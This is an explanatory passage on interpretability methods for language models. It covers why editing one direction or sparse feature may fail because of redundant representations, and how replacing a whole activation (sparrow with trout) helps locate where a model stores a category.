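In the earlier example, two numbers are both 1 for birds and −1 for fish. If the later layers use whichever number is larger, changing only one of them to −1 for a bird leaves the larger one at 1, so the model still predicts "feathers". The model switches to "scales" only if the researcher changes both.

Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds for phrase starts, which suggests that a simple property can be recovered from many directions, though not that later layers use them all. In the work on sparse features, changing one feature at a time moved countries successfully 83 per cent of the time, while changing whole groups of features did so 96 per cent of the time. Editing a single feature can therefore miss part of what the model uses.

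Models do not always have redundant copies of the information, however. Punzo and colleagues removed the animacy circuit from each model, searched again in what remained, and found no strong backup. A researcher who thinks redundancy explains a failed edit should therefore look for the other copies.

#### Copying the whole activation

If moving the activation at "sparrow" along the bird-to-fish direction does not change the model's output from "feathers" to "scales", a researcher can narrow down the cause by replacing the entire activation with the one at "trout" from the same layer. If the replacement produces "scales", the activation contains information that the model uses but the direction does not capture. If the model still outputs "feathers", it no longer depends on that token at that layer, and the researcher should try earlier layers or more tokens.

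Even if the complete replacement succeeds, it doesn't show that the model uses the category "fish", because it also carries over everything else about the trout. The model might predict scales from a stored fact about trout alone. To test the category, the researcher has to find a direction from other species and show that it makes the model predict scales and gills for the sparrow while still classifying it as an animal.
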